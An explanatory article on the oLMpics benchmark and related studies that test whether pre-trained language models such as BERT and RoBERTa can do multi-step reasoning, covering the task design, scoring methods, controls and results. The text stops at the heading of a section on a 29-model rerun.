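# Testing pre-trained language models on multi-step reasoning: oLMpics and related benchmarks

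## What pre-training is and what counts as a multi-step task

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words, given the words around them. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers train it on a very large body of text solely to predict words in that text. The resulting model can complete sentences and recall facts. *oLMpics* (Talmor, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) used eight reasoning tasks to test whether the language models of the day could also combine several steps, such as finding one fact and using it to look up another.

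### Predicting words

BERT, a Google model, learned by filling in blanks. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each passage at random and trained the network to recover them from the text on both sides. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a blank marker, swapped 10% for a random token and left 10% unchanged. They used this mixture because the blank marker does not appear when the model later trains on a particular task, so the network should not come to depend on it.

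The training loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct word, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Pre-training consists almost entirely of adjusting the network's parameters (its learned numerical weights) to lower this loss over 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, though BERT was also trained to predict whether one passage followed another in the source document. A model trained this way is called a masked language model. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) describes another masked language model, which keeps BERT's architecture and blank-filling task but drops the passage-order task, trains for longer and uses more than 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16. If RoBERTa passes a reasoning test that BERT fails, the likely cause is the data or the training recipe.

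The models of OpenAI's GPT family work from left to right. Each one predicts a token from the tokens before it, so the probability of a whole text is a product of next-word probabilities:

P(w₁ … w_N) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_N | w₁ … w_N₋₁)

The loss is the same as before, but it is now computed at every position. A left-to-right model is well suited to generating text because it can extend any passage one token at a time. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) describes next-token prediction as the typical way to train a large language model. The difference also affects testing, since researchers give a masked model a sentence with a blank to fill and a left-to-right model an unfinished sentence to continue.

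### Training after pre-training

A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model. Fine-tuning means training it further on labelled examples of one task. Devlin and colleagues added a single output layer to BERT for each task and then adjusted all the weights, which took an hour or less on one of Google's specialised processors.

Fine-tuning makes it hard to tell what a model learned in pre-training, because a good score afterwards may come from the fine-tuning examples. A zero-shot test avoids this problem by giving the model no training on the task and no worked examples in the prompt (the text a user gives the model). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) popularized an intermediate method, in which GPT-3 gets 10 to 100 worked examples in the prompt but its weights don't change. Success on a zero-shot test is evidence of the skill, provided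 no easier route leads to the same answer. But Talmor and colleagues point out that a failure may only mean the test sentence was awkwardly worded.

Post-training is the broader name for what developers do after pre-training to shape a model for use. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) includes in the term supervised fine-tuning, training on people's preferences between answers, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. These stages can take far less computation than pre-training. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, cites figures for OpenAI's early instruction-following models of 3,640 units of computation for pre-training GPT-3, 4.9 for the supervised stage and 60 for reinforcement learning. Post-training can still have large effects. DeepSeek's R1-Zero model went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the problems of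 a 2024 American mathematics competition during reinforcement learning that rewarded correct, properly formatted answers.

A chat model's score is weak evidence about pre-training alone. For this reason, Allen-Zhu (2025) tested only base models in *Physics of Language Models*. Few other recent tests are limited to base models.

### Steps, hops and where the facts are

Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, define multi-step reasoning as drawing a conclusion through intermediate steps, each building on the one before. The oLMpics tasks are simple enough to illustrate this.

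In a comparison task, the model is given a sentence about a 21-year-old and a 35-year-old speaker, and has to fill a blank with "younger" or "older". To do this, it has to represent both numbers and compare them. In a conjunction task, the answer must meet two conditions, as in "What is usually located at hand and used for writing?", where the choices are a pen, a spoon and a computer. A spoon is usually at hand and a computer is used for writing, but only a pen meets both conditions. Most later work has focused on composition. Talmor and colleagues give the example "When did the band where John Lennon played first form?" The question doesn't name the Beatles, so the model has to get from Lennon to the band, and then from the band to a year. Researchers call each of these retrievals a hop, the question a two-hop question, and the unstated Beatles the bridge entity.

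Pan and colleagues' definition fits only the last of these. In a conjunction neither condition depends on the other, so a model could check them in any order or both at once. Comparing two small numbers may be a single step for a model that has met them often enough. It seems fairer to say that all the oLMpics tasks require more than one piece of information, and that in composition the second step also needs the result of the first.

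The Lennon question relies on facts that it does not supply, so the model must have learned them in pre-training and stored them in its weights. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) proposed a working definition under which a model knows such a fact if it can fill the blank in a sentence that expresses it, such as "Dante was born in ___". They scored each model by how highly it ranked the right word among some 21,000 candidates. They regarded the result as a lower bound on what the model knows, since a different phrasing might have elicited a fact that theirs missed.

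A model can therefore fail a two-hop question on stored facts simply because it never knew one of them. To rule this out, testers have to check each hop separately, teach the single facts first, as Talmor and colleagues did, or put the facts in the prompt. Allen-Zhu's version puts three birth years ("Ann was born in 1987") and three links ("Bob was born in the same year as Ann") in the prompt, and the model has to complete the sentence "Bob was born in the year of". Of 64 models that Allen-Zhu trained from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, none reliably beat guessing, which gives 33.3%. The largest Transformers, the type of network that BERT and GPT also use, were partial exceptions at about 50%, but they lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text surrounded the facts.

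A model that recalls stored facts well can still be poor at using facts in the prompt. Allen-Zhu's linear models, an alternative to Transformers, matched or beat them on standard benchmarks, which largely test stored knowledge. But the linear models were unreliable at finding a single birth year stated in a 500-token prompt.

### Answering at once or writing the steps out

The results also depend on whether a model reasons latently or writes out a chain of thought. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* includes a question about which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Answering it takes two hops, first finding that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. A model that has to answer immediately must do both hops inside the network before it outputs "radon". This is latent reasoning, which Pan and colleagues call implicit. If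 the model first writes that Tesla died at 86 and then gives the element, the written part is a chain of thought.

A chain of thought lets a model do more computation before it answers. A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, and it produces each token with one pass through them. All the steps of a latent answer must fit, in the right order, into the passes made before the answer appears. Pan and colleagues describe studies that found that early layers work out the bridge entity and later layers use it. Many failures occurred when the model resolved the first hop too late in the stack, and researchers could repair some of them by feeding the late result back into an earlier layer. With a chain of thought, the model gets another full pass for every token it writes, and it can use the text written so far as memory.

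Türkoğlu reports that Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, solved 17.9% of a set of mathematical word problems when the worked examples in its prompt showed only answers, and 56.9% with the same weights when the examples also showed the steps. The gain was small or negative on problems with a single arithmetic operation, as expected if the benefit comes from having room for intermediate results.

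### What guessing would score

Suppose a model answers 34% of 300 three-choice questions correctly. That is 102 right answers, while random guessing would average 100, or 33.3%, which is called the chance baseline. Luck alone commonly moves a guesser's total by about eight in either direction, so the 34% is no evidence that the model can do the task. Scores were similarly close to chance on the oLMpics task of finding the oldest of three people, where the five pre-trained models scored between 29% and 33% zero-shot and a control model with no language-model pre-training scored 34%.

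Chance is too low a baseline when some answers are more common than others. Another oLMpics task offers five adverbs from "never" to "always", so random guessing gets 20%. Always choosing the most common answer, regardless of the question, would get 35.5%, which is the majority baseline. A model that scored 34% would be 14 points above chance but below the majority baseline.

### Statistical and logical competence

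Talmor and colleagues expected pre-trained models to struggle with the oLMpics tasks. Their intuition was that training a model to predict words from their neighbours teaches it which words tend to occur together. Those patterns don't determine whether one object has two properties at once, or which of two objects is bigger. RoBERTa's top completion of "Cats usually drink" was "coffee", which they attributed to how often coffee appears as a drink in the model's training text.

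Other results that year supported the same doubt. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another relied on crude cues such as shared words. BERT did very poorly on examples built so that these cues gave the wrong answer. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) tested models on picking the unstated assumption that makes an argument work. BERT's best run reached 77%, three points below untrained people. But BERT still reached 71% when it saw only the two candidate assumptions and not the argument, partly because the word "not" appeared more often in correct assumptions than in wrong ones. Niven and Kao then added a mirror image of every question, with the claim negated and the right answer switched, so that such cues could not help. BERT's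 best run fell to 53% and its average to 50%, which is chance.

In this dispute, statistical competence means relying on regularities that happen to accompany the right answer in some collection of text, while logical competence means applying a rule that holds in any collection. Both give the same answers on familiar material, so telling them apart requires changing the material and keeping the rule. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, later drew the distinction most precisely, using small puzzles made of facts and if-then rules. Puzzles with more rules are more likely to have a provable conclusion, so a model can beat guessing by counting the rules, without any deduction. BERT was nearly perfect on puzzles generated the same way as its training puzzles, but much worse on puzzles of the same kind generated another way. Valid deduction is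 the same in both sets, so Zhang and colleagues concluded that BERT had learned the statistical regularities.

These three studies give less clear evidence about pre-training, because in each of them the researchers had fine-tuned BERT on the task. Brown and colleagues warn that a large model fine-tuned on narrow data has more room to exploit accidental patterns, and Niven and Kao had only 1,210 training examples. *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) tests pre-training more directly, using BERT's own word predictions. BERT did well at naming a noun's category, struggled with harder inferences and clearly failed on the meaning of negation.

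The argument from the objective also has a gap, because predicting words can require reasoning. The only dependable way to predict what follows "Bob was born in the year of" is to make the two hops. The network was also able to represent a rule. Zhang and colleagues constructed by hand a set of weights with which BERT solves all their puzzles, but training did not find it. Experiments are needed to determine what a model learns from training on words. In 2026, Anand and colleagues still treated it as an open question whether the reasoning of language models follows logical structure or emerges from statistical patterns.

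The 2019 experiments tested small models. The larger BERT had 340 million parameters, and GPT-3, a year after oLMpics, had about five hundred times as many. The early scores describe models of that size, trained on that much text, and they measure only latent reasoning, because a model that fills in a blank or picks an option has nowhere to write its steps. Current models have to be tested both with and without the chance to write out their steps. Even without it, models have improved greatly since 2019. According to *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a 2026 study from Redwood Research, GPT-5.5 can immediately answer questions that take people roughly three minutes, with about 50% accuracy, and that time has doubled about every year since 2019.

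## How the oLMpics tests were built

Alon Talmor, Yanai Elazar, Yoav Goldberg and Jonathan Berant built oLMpics from eight sets of short multiple-choice items. Most of the design is meant to separate what a model learned in pre-training from what it learned in fine-tuning.

### The eight tasks

The table gives one item from each task, with the correct option first. The human scores come from two of the authors, who agreed 92% of the time, so the scores are only a rough check that the items have sensible answers. The last column gives the number of test items in the copy of the data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets.

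| Task | Example | Options | Human score | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-Never | A chicken ___ has horns. | never, rarely, sometimes, often, always | 91% | 280 |
| Age Comparison | A 21 year old person is ___ than me in age, If I am a 35 year old person. | younger, older | 100% | 500 |
| Objects Comparison | The size of a airplane is ___ than the size of a house. | larger, smaller | 100% | 500 |
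| Antonym Negation | It was ___ hot, it was really cold. | not, really | 90% | 500 |
| Property Conjunction | What is usually located at hand and used for writing? | pen, spoon, computer | 92% | 483 |
| Taxonomy Conjunction | A ferry and a floatplane are both a type of ___. | vehicle, airplane, boat | 85% | 599 |
| Encyclopedic Composition | When did the band where Junior Cony played first form? | 1978, 1977, 1980 | 85% | 500 |
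| Multi-Hop Composition | Of three people aged 23, 38 and 31, the ___ is oldest. (paraphrased) | second, first, third | 100% | 500 |

Only Encyclopedic Composition, which includes the Lennon question, and Multi-Hop Composition require several hops. In Multi-Hop Composition, a model has to find the highest age and then identify its position in the list.

Most of the items come from templates, which is why some have errors like "a airplane". The template slots take numbers in Age Comparison, but for most of the other tasks Talmor and colleagues filled them from existing resources, such as Wikidata (a public database of facts) and ConceptNet (a database of relations between everyday concepts). To make a Property Conjunction item, they looked up a concept with two recorded properties. A stop sign, for example, is found in a street and is related to an octagon. They then added two wrong options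 that each had only one of those properties, in this case a car and math.

These wrong options make the task harder, but they also affect how to interpret a score. A model that ignored the octagon and looked only for something found in a street would still rule out math. Choosing between the remaining two options, it would score about 50%, well above the 33% chance baseline, without combining the two conditions. The same applies to Taxonomy Conjunction, where "boat" fits the ferry but not the floatplane.

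The Always-Never statements come partly from BERT-large's top 20 completions of sentences such as "cats have ___". Crowd workers then chose the right adverb for each statement. The statements that are never true are therefore ones that BERT-large ranked as likely, which may make the task especially hard for BERT.

Where they could, Talmor and colleagues also used different material for training and testing. In Objects Comparison they trained on animals and tested on general objects such as a nail or the sun. In Taxonomy Conjunction they tested on food and animals and trained on other categories.

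### Scoring a hidden word

Six of the tasks use the same blank-filling that BERT and RoBERTa did in pre-training. The tester replaces the missing word with the blank marker and runs the network once. For each position in the sentence, the network computes a vector (a list of numbers, 1,024 of them in the large models) that depends on the whole sentence. The model's output layers, a small network fitted during pre-training to predict words from such vectors, then process the vector at the blank. They produce a list of scores, l, with one score for every entry in a vocabulary of tens of thousands.

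The test allows only two to five candidate words. Talmor and colleagues therefore add a second list, m, which is 0 for each candidate and minus infinity for every other word, and convert the sums to probabilities:

p = softmax(m + l), which means p(word) = exp(m_word + l_word) / Σ exp(m + l), summed over the whole vocabulary

Since exp(−∞) is 0, every word outside the candidates gets a probability of zero. Suppose the scores are 7 for "taller", 6 for "younger" and 4 for "older". The mask excludes "taller", so "younger" gets e⁶ / (e⁶ + e⁴), or 88%, and "older" gets 12%. The model's answer is the candidate with the highest probability, here "younger". The mask never changes the order of the candidates, but a model can get an item right even if, before masking, it gave both candidates a tiny probability compared with the excluded words.

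This procedure reads the model's probabilities instead of asking it a question about the sentence. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, found that a model's answers to questions about language were generally worse evidence of what it knew than its probabilities, and that failing such questions doesn't establish that the model lacks the knowledge. However, many commercial models don't give testers access to their probabilities.

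The procedure also doesn't work directly for a left-to-right model, which can't see the words after the blank. Lialin, Zhao and colleagues (2022) got around this in *Life after BERT*, which ran the suite on 29 models. For each candidate, they wrote out the complete sentence, added up the log-probabilities of its words and picked the candidate whose sentence had the highest total. The words before the blank are the same in every version, so only the candidate and the words after it affect the choice. In "A 41 year old person age is younger than a 42 year old person", the choice therefore depends partly on the probability the model gives "42" after "younger than a".

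### Questions with longer answers

Blank-filling only works if every candidate is a single entry in the vocabulary. "Stop sign" isn't, and neither are many of the names and places in Encyclopedic Composition, so Property Conjunction and Encyclopedic Composition use a question-answering format. The language model processes the question joined to one candidate at a time. A small network turns the vector at the first position of each pair into a score, and a softmax over these scores gives the probabilities of the candidates.

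This small network has no counterpart in pre-training, so its weights start out random and a zero-shot result would be meaningless. Talmor and colleagues also trained the entire model in this format, not just the new layers. Scores on these two tasks, which unfortunately include one of the two multi-hop tasks, are therefore weaker evidence about pre-training than scores on the other six.

oLMpics ran Age Comparison in both formats to see how much the format affected the results. The question-answering version needed more training examples, but RoBERTa-large still did best with the fewest examples.

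Encyclopedic Composition has an extra stage. Talmor and colleagues first taught each model the single facts behind both the training and test questions, such as which company Bill Gates established, and only then trained it to answer the composed questions.

The lack of a zero-shot score is a limit of BERT-style models, not of the tasks. T5, a Google model, can fill one gap with several words, so Lialin and colleagues scored each answer by multiplying the probabilities of its words. The resulting zero-shot scores were all fairly close to chance. This method puts longer answers at a disadvantage, because every extra word lowers the product.

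### Learning curves

A model can fail a zero-shot test because the wording is unfamiliar, even if it has the skill being tested. Talmor and colleagues assumed that a model with the skill needs only a few examples to get used to the wording, while a model without it needs many. They therefore trained each model on 62, 125, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples and measured its accuracy at each size. They averaged the results over runs with different random seeds, using six runs for the small sizes and three for the larger ones.

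In the blank-filling tasks, oLMpics froze the model and trained only its output layers. The vector at the blank therefore stays as pre-training left it, and training can change only how the output layers use it.

Two figures summarise each curve. MAX is the highest accuracy at any training set size. WS is a weighted average of the seven accuracies, with weights of 0.23, 0.20, 0.17, 0.14, 0.11, 0.08 and 0.07 from the smallest size to the largest, so 60% of the weight falls on the three smallest. Suppose one model scores 90% at every size, and another scores 50% up to 500 examples and then 60%, 80% and 90%. Both have a MAX of 90, but the first has a WS of 90 and the second about 56. A high MAX with a low WS suggests that the model learned the task from the examples.

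### Controls

Even a small output network can learn a lot from 4,000 examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had raised this problem for studies that train a small network on a frozen model's vectors. The results of such studies depend on what the network learns as well as on what the vectors contain. They proposed training the same network on a task that only the network itself could learn, so that a high score there would show how much it was contributing. Talmor and colleagues followed a related idea by removing the language from the inputs.

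The No Language control keeps only the blank and the task's arguments. An Age Comparison item shrinks to "24 ___ 55", and the candidate words "older" and "younger" become "blah" and "ya". If a model learns this as fast as it learns the full sentences, its knowledge of the words wasn't helping. The Perturbed Language control keeps the sentence but replaces its key words with nonsense from a list of ten words, such as "foo" and "wee". Replacing "than" and "age" in an Age Comparison item gives something like "A 21 year old person is ___ blah me in da".

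Language sensitivity, the measure for both controls, is the model's accuracy on the normal items minus its accuracy on the control, averaged along the learning curve with the WS weights. Talmor and colleagues set negative differences to zero, so noise can only raise the figure, and a sensitivity of 1 or 2 means very little.

Another control trains only the last of the output layers. If the model still performs well, a nearly fixed procedure can read the answer off its vectors, so most of its ability on the task came from pre-training.

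oLMpics also includes baselines without language-model pre-training. For the blank-filling tasks, the baseline represents each of the first 20 words or word pieces by 50 numbers from GloVe, an older method that gives a word the same vector in every sentence, and feeds the resulting 1,000 numbers into output layers of the same kind. For the question-answering tasks, the baseline is ESIM, an earlier network for comparing two texts, which also uses GloVe vectors. Because GloVe vectors come from statistics on a large body of text, these baselines have some information about words, but they have no pre-training in how words combine in a sentence.

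### Age Comparison step by step

For the Age Comparison task, Talmor and colleagues trained models on ages from 43 to 120 and tested them on ages from 15 to 38, so no age from training appears in the test. A model could do fairly well on the training items by learning that low numbers go with "younger", but every age in the test is low by the standards of the training set, so the model would answer "younger" every time and score about 50%.

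The age comparison test uses only ages from 15 to 38, which form 552 ordered pairs of different ages, so success means comparing 24 numbers with each other.

The results below are in percent or percentage points. BERT-WWM is a version of BERT-large that was pre-trained by hiding whole words instead of pieces of words.

| Model | Zero-shot | WS | MAX | WS, last layer only | MAX, last layer only | Sensitivity, nonsense words | Sensitivity, arguments only |
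|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 98 | 98 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 31 | 51 |
| RoBERTa-base | 68 | 75 | 91 | 69 | 84 | 24 | 25 |
| BERT-WWM | 70 | 82 | 100 | 69 | 85 | 13 | 15 |
| BERT-large | 50 | 52 | 57 | 50 | 51 | 1 | 0 |
| BERT-base | 49 | 49 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Baseline | 49 | 58 | 79 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

RoBERTa-large passes every check. It gets 98% with no training, barely needs the training examples, and does almost as well when only its last layer is trained. Its accuracy falls from nearly 100% to chance when the arguments-only control removes the sentence, which gives a sensitivity of 51. The skill must have come from pre-training, and it depends on the words around the numbers.

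BERT-WWM also reaches 100% in the end, so the two models have equal MAX scores. But its zero-shot score is 70%, and its arguments-only sensitivity is 15, so it still averages about 67% on items like "24 ___ 55". Much of its final score therefore comes from learning to compare bare numbers during the experiment. Talmor and colleagues concluded that it handled the task partly through fine-tuning.

Chance is too low a bar after training, since the baseline reaches a MAX of 79% without any language-model pre-training. BERT-large does worse, with a MAX of 57%. The baseline's output layers receive the vectors of all the words, including both ages, while BERT-large's receive only the vector at the blank. Presumably BERT-large's pre-training never taught it to carry the comparison into that vector in a usable form.

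Lialin and colleagues got nearly the same zero-shot results when they repeated the test, with 98.6% for RoBERTa-large and 50.6% for BERT-large. The largest T5 they tested, with 2.8 billion parameters, scored 100%, but a later version with different training data and small changes to the network scored 49.4%. The four sizes of GPT-2 scored between 48% and 70%, with the largest at 52%. Size alone doesn't predict success on this task, which seems to depend on details of training that nobody has identified.

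### Why a failure proves less than a success

Talmor and colleagues tried several phrasings of each task by hand and kept the one with the highest average zero-shot accuracy across all the models. They concluded that a model that does well has the skill, but one that does badly may also have it and have failed because of the wording. A model can also fail because it lacks background knowledge, such as how big a nail is.

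An earlier version of the oLMpics paper used the sentence "A 21 year old person age is ___ than a 35 year old person", and RoBERTa-base scored 37%, which is worse than guessing. With the sentence in the published version, it scored 68%. RoBERTa-large went from 96% to 98%. Other details may have changed between the versions, but the new wording is the most likely cause of the higher scores.

Other researchers also found that changing the prompt can change a model's score. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, searched automatically for better prompts on a test of stored facts and raised accuracy from 31.1% to 39.6% without changing the model. Lialin and colleagues found that adding a full stop at the end of the sentence moved the oLMpics score by more than ten points in 6% of cases.

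Picking the phrasing by its score also inflates the results slightly, because some phrasings will do better by luck. With 500 items, the inflation is a few points at most, so it matters for a score of 53% but not for one of 98%.

A model may fail a zero-shot test only because the wording is unfamiliar, and the learning curves partly address this problem. BERT-large had up to 4,000 examples to get used to the wording of Age Comparison and still scored only 57%, so odd phrasing is no longer a good explanation. The information may still be somewhere in the network but not at the position where the test reads it.

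Later work supports the caution about failures. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of always treating a failed test as a missing ability, when something else, such as the question's format, may have caused the failure. The other half of the asymmetry is more doubtful. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that passing a single test doesn't establish a capacity any more than failing one disproves it. The reason, according to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), is that high accuracy may come from shallow heuristics that the test didn't control for.

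Age Comparison is open to this objection. A model that answered "younger" whenever the first number was smaller would get every item right without using the rest of the sentence. The language controls suggest that RoBERTa-large did not rely on this shortcut alone, since it needed the words around the numbers to do well. But they don't show that it understood those words, and when Talmor and colleagues changed the numbers, they found signs that it sometimes compared the values and ignored the sentence.

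## What the oLMpics tests found

Pre-training barely helped the five models in oLMpics on the two multi-hop tasks, Multi-Hop Composition and Encyclopedic Composition. RoBERTa-large did much better on some of the other tasks, but it often failed when the numbers or wording changed. A 2022 rerun on 29 models found the same weakness on multi-hop questions, although there is little evidence for its explanation of this weakness.

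### Finding the oldest of three people

RoBERTa-large seemed likely to do well on Multi-Hop Composition. It compares two ages correctly 98% of the time without further training, and finding the oldest of three people takes only two such comparisons. It then only has to fill the blank with that person's place in the list.

These results are from the journal version of Talmor and colleagues' paper and are in percent or percentage points. WS gives the most weight to scores after little training, and MAX is the best score at any training set size.

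| Model | Zero-shot | WS | MAX | MAX, last layer only | Sensitivity, nonsense words | Sensitivity, arguments only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 29 | 36 | 49 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 33 | 32 | 40 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| BERT-WWM | 33 | 41 | 65 | 36 | 6 | 4 |
| BERT-large | 33 | 32 | 35 | 34 | 0 | 3 |
| BERT-base | 32 | 33 | 35 | 35 | 0 | 2 |
| Baseline | 34 | 35 | 48 | – | 1 | 0 |

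Without training, no model beat the 33% that guessing would get. RoBERTa-large seems to have predicted the right kind of word, since "first", "second" and "third" were all among its ten most likely words for the blank, but it couldn't reliably pick the correct one.

Only BERT-WWM improved much from training the output layers on up to 4,000 examples, and it reached 65% only as the training set approached its full size. Its best score was 36% when the researchers trained just the last layer, so its vectors didn't already hold the answer in a form that a simple procedure could extract. It also learned almost as well from bare numbers as from whole sentences. The other four models peaked between 35% and 49%, and the baseline peaked at 48%. Talmor and colleagues concluded that the models learned whatever they knew of this task during the experiment.

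Even the 65% is approximate. In an earlier version of the paper, BERT-WWM reached 74% and the baseline 52%.

The test also doesn't show which step went wrong. A model could identify the oldest person and still fail because it can't count places, and none of the eight tasks checks whether a model can name a given person's position in a list, as in "the 38 year old is the ___". The test is also harder because, as in Age Comparison, the test ages are all lower than the training ages, so a model has to learn a procedure that works outside the training range.

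### Combining facts about the world

The Encyclopedic Composition questions come from three templates. One asks when a person's band formed, another asks for the spouse of the actor in a given work, and the third asks where the company a person founded is headquartered. Talmor and colleagues chose wrong options that were hard to rule out, such as a year close to the right one or another city in the same country.

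The question-answering format rules out a zero-shot test, so all the scores below come from trained models.

| Model | WS | MAX | Sensitivity, nonsense words | Sensitivity, arguments only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 42 | 50 | 0 | 2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 41 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| BERT-WWM | 47 | 53 | 1 | 4 |
| BERT-large | 45 | 51 | 1 | 4 |
| BERT-base | 43 | 48 | 0 | 3 |
| Baseline | 49 | 54 | 3 | 0 |

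The baseline, a network without pre-training, scored higher than every pre-trained model. Its one-point lead over BERT-WWM is not meaningful, because chance alone moves a score by about two points on a test of 500 questions. But if pre-training had taught the models to compose facts, they should have scored well above the baseline.

All six scores are above the 33% chance baseline, so the models learned something, but it may not have been composition. A model that could rule out one of the three options and guess between the other two would get 50%. The low sensitivities also suggest that the models weren't working through the questions. A model that was looking up "the band where John Lennon played" should do worse when nonsense replaces the key words, but these models lost at most a point.

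This is the oLMpics task closest to two-hop reasoning over stored facts, but it leaves open whether the models remembered the facts. Talmor and colleagues don't give a score for the single facts after the teaching stage. Suppose a model can combine any two facts it remembers and guesses when it is missing one. If it remembers each fact with probability p, independently of the others, its expected score is:

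p² + (1 − p²) / 3

Forgetting alone could explain a score of 50% only if the models kept about half of the facts they had just learned (p = 0.5). That seems low for facts the researchers had trained them on directly, though the later training on composed questions may have overwritten some of them.

### Ages and birth years

RoBERTa-large passed all the controls on Age Comparison, and Talmor and colleagues then tested whether it was comparing ages or just numbers. They wrote a second sentence, "A person born in ___ is ___ than me in age, If i was born in ___", in which the answer reverses because the person with the lower number is older. They then put both ages and birth years into each sentence.

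| Sentence | With typical ages | With typical birth years |
|---|---|---|
| "A 21 year old person is ___ than me in age…" | 98% correct | Always "older" |
| "A person born in 1980 is ___ than me in age…" | 12% correct | 76% correct |

RoBERTa-large did fairly well when the numbers were typical for the context. It could correctly identify a person born in 1980 as older than one born in 2000, which takes more than associating low numbers with "younger".

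The 12% is the most informative result. Random guessing would score about 50%, so RoBERTa-large was systematically choosing the wrong word. Given two people born in the years 21 and 35, it usually answered that the first was younger, as if the numbers were ages, despite the words "born in". With birth years in the age sentence, it always answered "older", which would be right about half the time. Talmor and colleagues suggest that this may come from a slight preference for "older" they saw in neutral sentences.

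"A person born in 21" is strange wording, and a hurried human reader might also take 21 for an age. But someone who applied the rule that people born earlier are older would get these items right. RoBERTa-large seems instead to have learned separate patterns for numbers that look like ages and numbers that look like years. The researchers put its reliable range at roughly 15 to 105 for comparing ages and 1920 to 2000 for comparing birth years.

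### The other five tasks

The table below gives scores in percent for the remaining tasks. Property Conjunction, like Encyclopedic Composition, has no zero-shot scores.

| Task | Chance | Zero-shot, RoBERTa-large | Zero-shot, other four models | Highest MAX | Baseline MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects Comparison | 50 | 84 | 50–56 | 91 (RoBERTa-large) | 74 |
| Antonym Negation | 50 | 75 | 51–57 | 91 (RoBERTa-large) | 80 |
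| Always-Never | 20 | 14 | 10–22 | 57 (BERT-WWM) | 56 |
| Taxonomy Conjunction | 33 | 45 | 46–53 | 59 (RoBERTa-base) | 47 |
| Property Conjunction | 33 | – | – | 87 (RoBERTa-large) | 49 |

RoBERTa-large was the only model to do well on Objects Comparison before fine-tuning, and its accuracy dropped by 26 points on average when the arguments-only control removed the language. Pre-training must have taught it something about sizes. Talmor and colleagues list its answers for every pair of eight objects, from a nail to the sun, in both orders. It got 47 of the 56 right, and in all nine errors it gave the same answer whichever object came first. For example, it answered that a table is larger than the sun and also that the sun is larger than a table. A model that looked up two sizes and compared them wouldn't contradict itself like this. RoBERTa-large answered "larger" in most comparisons with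 the sun, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

In Antonym Negation, the right answer is "not" if the two adjectives are opposites and "really" if they mean the same thing. After training, BERT-large reached 82%, against 80% for the baseline. Only RoBERTa-large clearly beat the baseline, and its 75% zero-shot score doesn't mean that it had mastered negation. In their rerun, Lialin and colleagues compared how models completed pairs of sentences such as "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___". RoBERTa-large changed its answer in 33% of cases when "not" was added, and ALBERT, a Google model, in 5%.

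Every model did badly on Always-Never. Before training, all of them scored far below the majority baseline of 35.5%, and after training, the best model beat it by only one point. The trained models almost never chose "rarely" or "often", which were the right answers to 19% of the training items. Talmor and colleagues suspect that part of the problem is reporting bias: people seldom write down what everyone knows, such as that a rhinoceros never has fur. They cite a study that found a similar bias in people born blind, who also learn much of what they know about animals' appearance from language. If they are right, the models' failure is more one of knowledge than of reasoning.

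The sentence summarizing the results in the oLMpics paper lists Always-Never among the tasks on which RoBERTa-large performed well. The journal version keeps this claim, although the summary table beside it gives no model any credit for Always-Never. The table does give credit for Age Comparison, which the sentence omits, so Talmor and colleagues most likely wrote the wrong task name.

In the Taxonomy Conjunction task, models often chose a category that fit only one of the two things named. Asked what "a crow and a horse" are both a type of, RoBERTa-large tended to answer "bird" instead of "animal". When a wrong option was closer to one of the two things than the right answer was, the models chose it 80% of the time. This explains why the zero-shot scores, at 45% to 53%, are close to the 50% that a model would get by considering only one of the two.

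On Property Conjunction, RoBERTa-large reached 87%, well above the 50% that a model would get by checking only one of the two conditions. It is hard to tell when the model learned to check both. The researchers trained the whole network, and the models' WS scores (40 to 49) were close to the baseline's 39. Replacing "and" with a nonsense word lowered scores by at most two points. Every training question joined its conditions with the same word, so a model could learn from the answers that both conditions mattered, without understanding "and".

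Talmor and colleagues also built a version with "but not" in place of "and", where the right answer has one property and lacks the other. The best scores were higher still, between 79% and 96%, but the models again gained little over the baseline and barely used the language. The models seem to have had the facts they needed, but it is unclear whether they could already combine them.

### Why the models differ

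RoBERTa-large and BERT-WWM share an architecture, so the large gap between them on some tasks must come from the data or the training. One possibility is that the words in the tests are more common in RoBERTa's training text. To check this, Talmor and colleagues computed how frequent each task's content words were in the two models' training texts and correlated the difference with which model did better. The rank correlation was 0.22, where 1 would mean that word frequency predicted the results perfectly.

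A correlation of 0.22 across only eight tasks is almost no evidence. The check also covers only single words. RoBERTa's text might contain more sentences that compare ages, for instance, without containing more of each word. The cause of the gap is still unknown. But if one model learns to compare ages and another with the same design doesn't, the second model's failure doesn't show that the design or the word-prediction objective prevents models from learning the skill.

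### The rerun on 29 models

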